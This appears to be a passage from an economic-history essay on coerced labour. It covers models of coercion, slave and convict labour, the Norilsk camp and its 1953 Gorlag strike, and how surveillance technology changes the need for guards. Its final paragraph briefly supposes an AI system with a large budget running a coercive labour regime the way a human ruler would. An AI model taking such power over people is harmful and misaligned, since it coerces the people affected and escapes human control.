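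A shortage of labour can increase or reduce coercion, because it may raise both workers' outside options and the price of what they produce. Coercion falls only if the effect on outside options is larger. This may explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death, when surviving peasants could move to towns, but later grew stronger in parts of eastern Europe as the population fell. Towns there were few and weak, and western Europe was buying the region's grain.

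Norilsk had every condition that favours coercion in the model. Someone who escaped into the tundra in winter would probably die there, so the camp needed much less guarding. Wartime demand made nickel more valuable, and prisoners' days off nearly disappeared. The government also kept people in Norilsk by law after their release. In 1950 the camp's director reported 25,000 "free" workers, but about 20,000 of them were former convicts, deportees or exiles, many of whom could not legally leave the city.

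The comparison has limits, because camp managers answered to planners rather than to a market. The model also assumes that an employer can buy any amount of coercion at a known cost, so it leaves out guards who fall asleep, take bribes or refuse to shoot.

### Force and skilled work

Force works better for jobs that mainly require effort than for jobs that mainly require care, a distinction Fenoaltea (1984) draws in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*. An overseer can see whether someone is carrying rocks and can threaten pain to make them carry more. It is much harder to see whether someone is pruning a vine properly, and a frightened or angry worker may do it badly. Employers therefore do better with ordinary rewards when the work requires care.

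In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while free workers did the skilled cutting at the rock face. Fenoaltea notes that the better way of arranging a galley's oars required skilled rowers, although the work of galley slaves, like carrying and grinding ore, seems to require only effort.

Careless or resentful workers can also do damage. Fenoaltea estimates that an enslaved worker in the American South in 1860 used about $200 worth of easily damaged property, such as tools and animals. That was a quarter of an average slave's price. On a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements in one enslaved worker's care had cost about five times as much as the worker.

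Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another explanation. In their model, employers use more coercion on more productive workers because they have more to gain from them. A coerced worker therefore has a reason not to learn skills that are useful only to the present employer, and would rather learn skills that would be useful after escaping. The worker may even want to sabotage the equipment.

Norilsk fits both explanations fairly well. Prisoners did most of the digging, and the camp often rewarded those with unusual skills instead of threatening them more harshly. In 1942 an imprisoned engineer named Gayevsky suggested an improvement that saved 185,100 roubles. The camp gave him 100 roubles and the right to eat engineers' meals, which he seems to have valued more than the money. But suspicion also kept prisoners out of skilled posts. When the war began, managers removed them from senior positions,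 either for security or to give the jobs to Communist Party officials who wanted to avoid the army. Managers let prisoners return to specialist work from 1943.

### Who makes the guards obey

A camp that saves on wages has to spend some of the savings on guards. In the miner example, coercion stops being profitable if a guard costs more than 480 euros a week. Guards could also work elsewhere, and few people would choose to guard a camp through an Arctic winter. The employer could pay them well, persuade them that the prisoners are enemies, or force them to serve.

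Forcing guards to serve only creates a need for more guards. Suppose a camp of 90,000 prisoners needs one guard for every ten, or 9,000. If fear alone kept those guards at their posts, it might take 900 officers to watch them and 90 commanders to watch the officers. Somewhere in this chain, some people must carry out orders without being watched. Hume made the same point about the sultan's soldiers.

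The Soviet system used fear even against senior officials in this chain. Norilsk's first director, Vladimir Matveev, told Moscow that its targets were unrealistic in the Arctic. The police arrested him in 1938 and a tribunal sentenced him to death, though he eventually received 15 years in prison instead. The state executed Genrikh Yagoda, the NKVD chief who had signed the order creating the camp, in 1938. It executed his successor, Nikolai Yezhov, in 1940 and Beria in 1953.

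Such a system may work even if nobody in it is willing. Each guard may obey only because he expects the others to obey and to punish him if he doesn't. This can keep thousands of people in line, but their expectations of each other can change quickly when a ruler dies or when people start to doubt who is in charge.

### The 1953 uprising

After Stalin died in March 1953, an amnesty that month freed more than a million prisoners across the Soviet Union, but it left out most political prisoners with long sentences. Norilsk held many of them in a separate special camp called Gorlag, or the Mining Camp. Its rules were harsher than the main camp's, and one woman remembered that prisoners there had to work in any weather. The 1950 decree on prisoners' wages had excluded special camps.

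In late May, after guards had shot several prisoners, Gorlag's inmates began refusing to work. Well over 10,000 people took part across different sections of the camp. They raised black flags and demanded shorter hours, an end to the shootings, the right to write to their families and a commission from Moscow to hear their complaints.

The guards could confine the strikers but could not make them dig. A commission arrived in June and offered shorter working days and more letters home. It also agreed to remove the bars from barrack windows and the numbers from prisoners' clothing. Some sections then went back to work. Troops retook the others separately and stormed the last in early August, killing dozens there. Estimates of the total death toll vary widely.

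The soldiers did not refuse to fire, so an institution that relies on guards to use force may find them willing. But the strike had stopped much of the work for weeks, and the authorities tried concessions before they used force on that scale. Prisoners with 25-year sentences also had less to lose from a strike than prisoners who were earning credits towards release.

In 1954 the government closed Gorlag and moved the Norilsk plant from the police ministry to civilian industry. The main camp closed in 1956. Strikes at Norilsk and other camps, such as Vorkuta and Kengir, probably made these decisions easier but do not fully explain them, because the new leaders had already released many prisoners and cancelled several large Gulag construction projects before the strikes began.

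### Watching workers with machines

Cheap surveillance could reduce the number of people needed to coerce workers. Norilsk needed brigade leaders, record keepers and inspectors to find out who was working, and some of them falsified the records. An automatic scale that weighed each miner's ore would have made this falsification, known as *tufta*, much harder. It would also have helped Moscow supervise the managers, whose reports were hard to check from so far away.

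Delivery and ride-hailing platforms already monitor millions of workers with few human supervisors. Electronic ankle tags let courts track offenders at home without posting a guard at every door. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers use more coercion when it becomes cheaper. Better monitoring might therefore reduce the number of guards in existing camps and also spread coercion to jobs where guards used to cost too much.

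These systems do not do all of a guard's work, however. A platform can close a driver's account, but that would not force the driver to keep working. If an offender cuts off an ankle tag, the police are alerted, but someone still has to make the arrest. At Norilsk in 1953, everybody knew that the prisoners had stopped working, and the authorities still needed soldiers to enter the camp. Cameras are also better at showing whether someone is at their post than whether they are working carefully.

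Needing fewer guards could make a coercive institution more secure. If cameras let 900 guards do the work of 9,000, the employer could pay each guard ten times as much for the same total cost and choose the most loyal. An AI system with a large budget could do this as easily as a human ruler. But one guard for every 100 prisoners is enough only while most prisoners obey. If they all refused at once, as in Gorlag, the 900 would need outside help, and a few dozen guards changing sides would matter far more than it would among 9,000.
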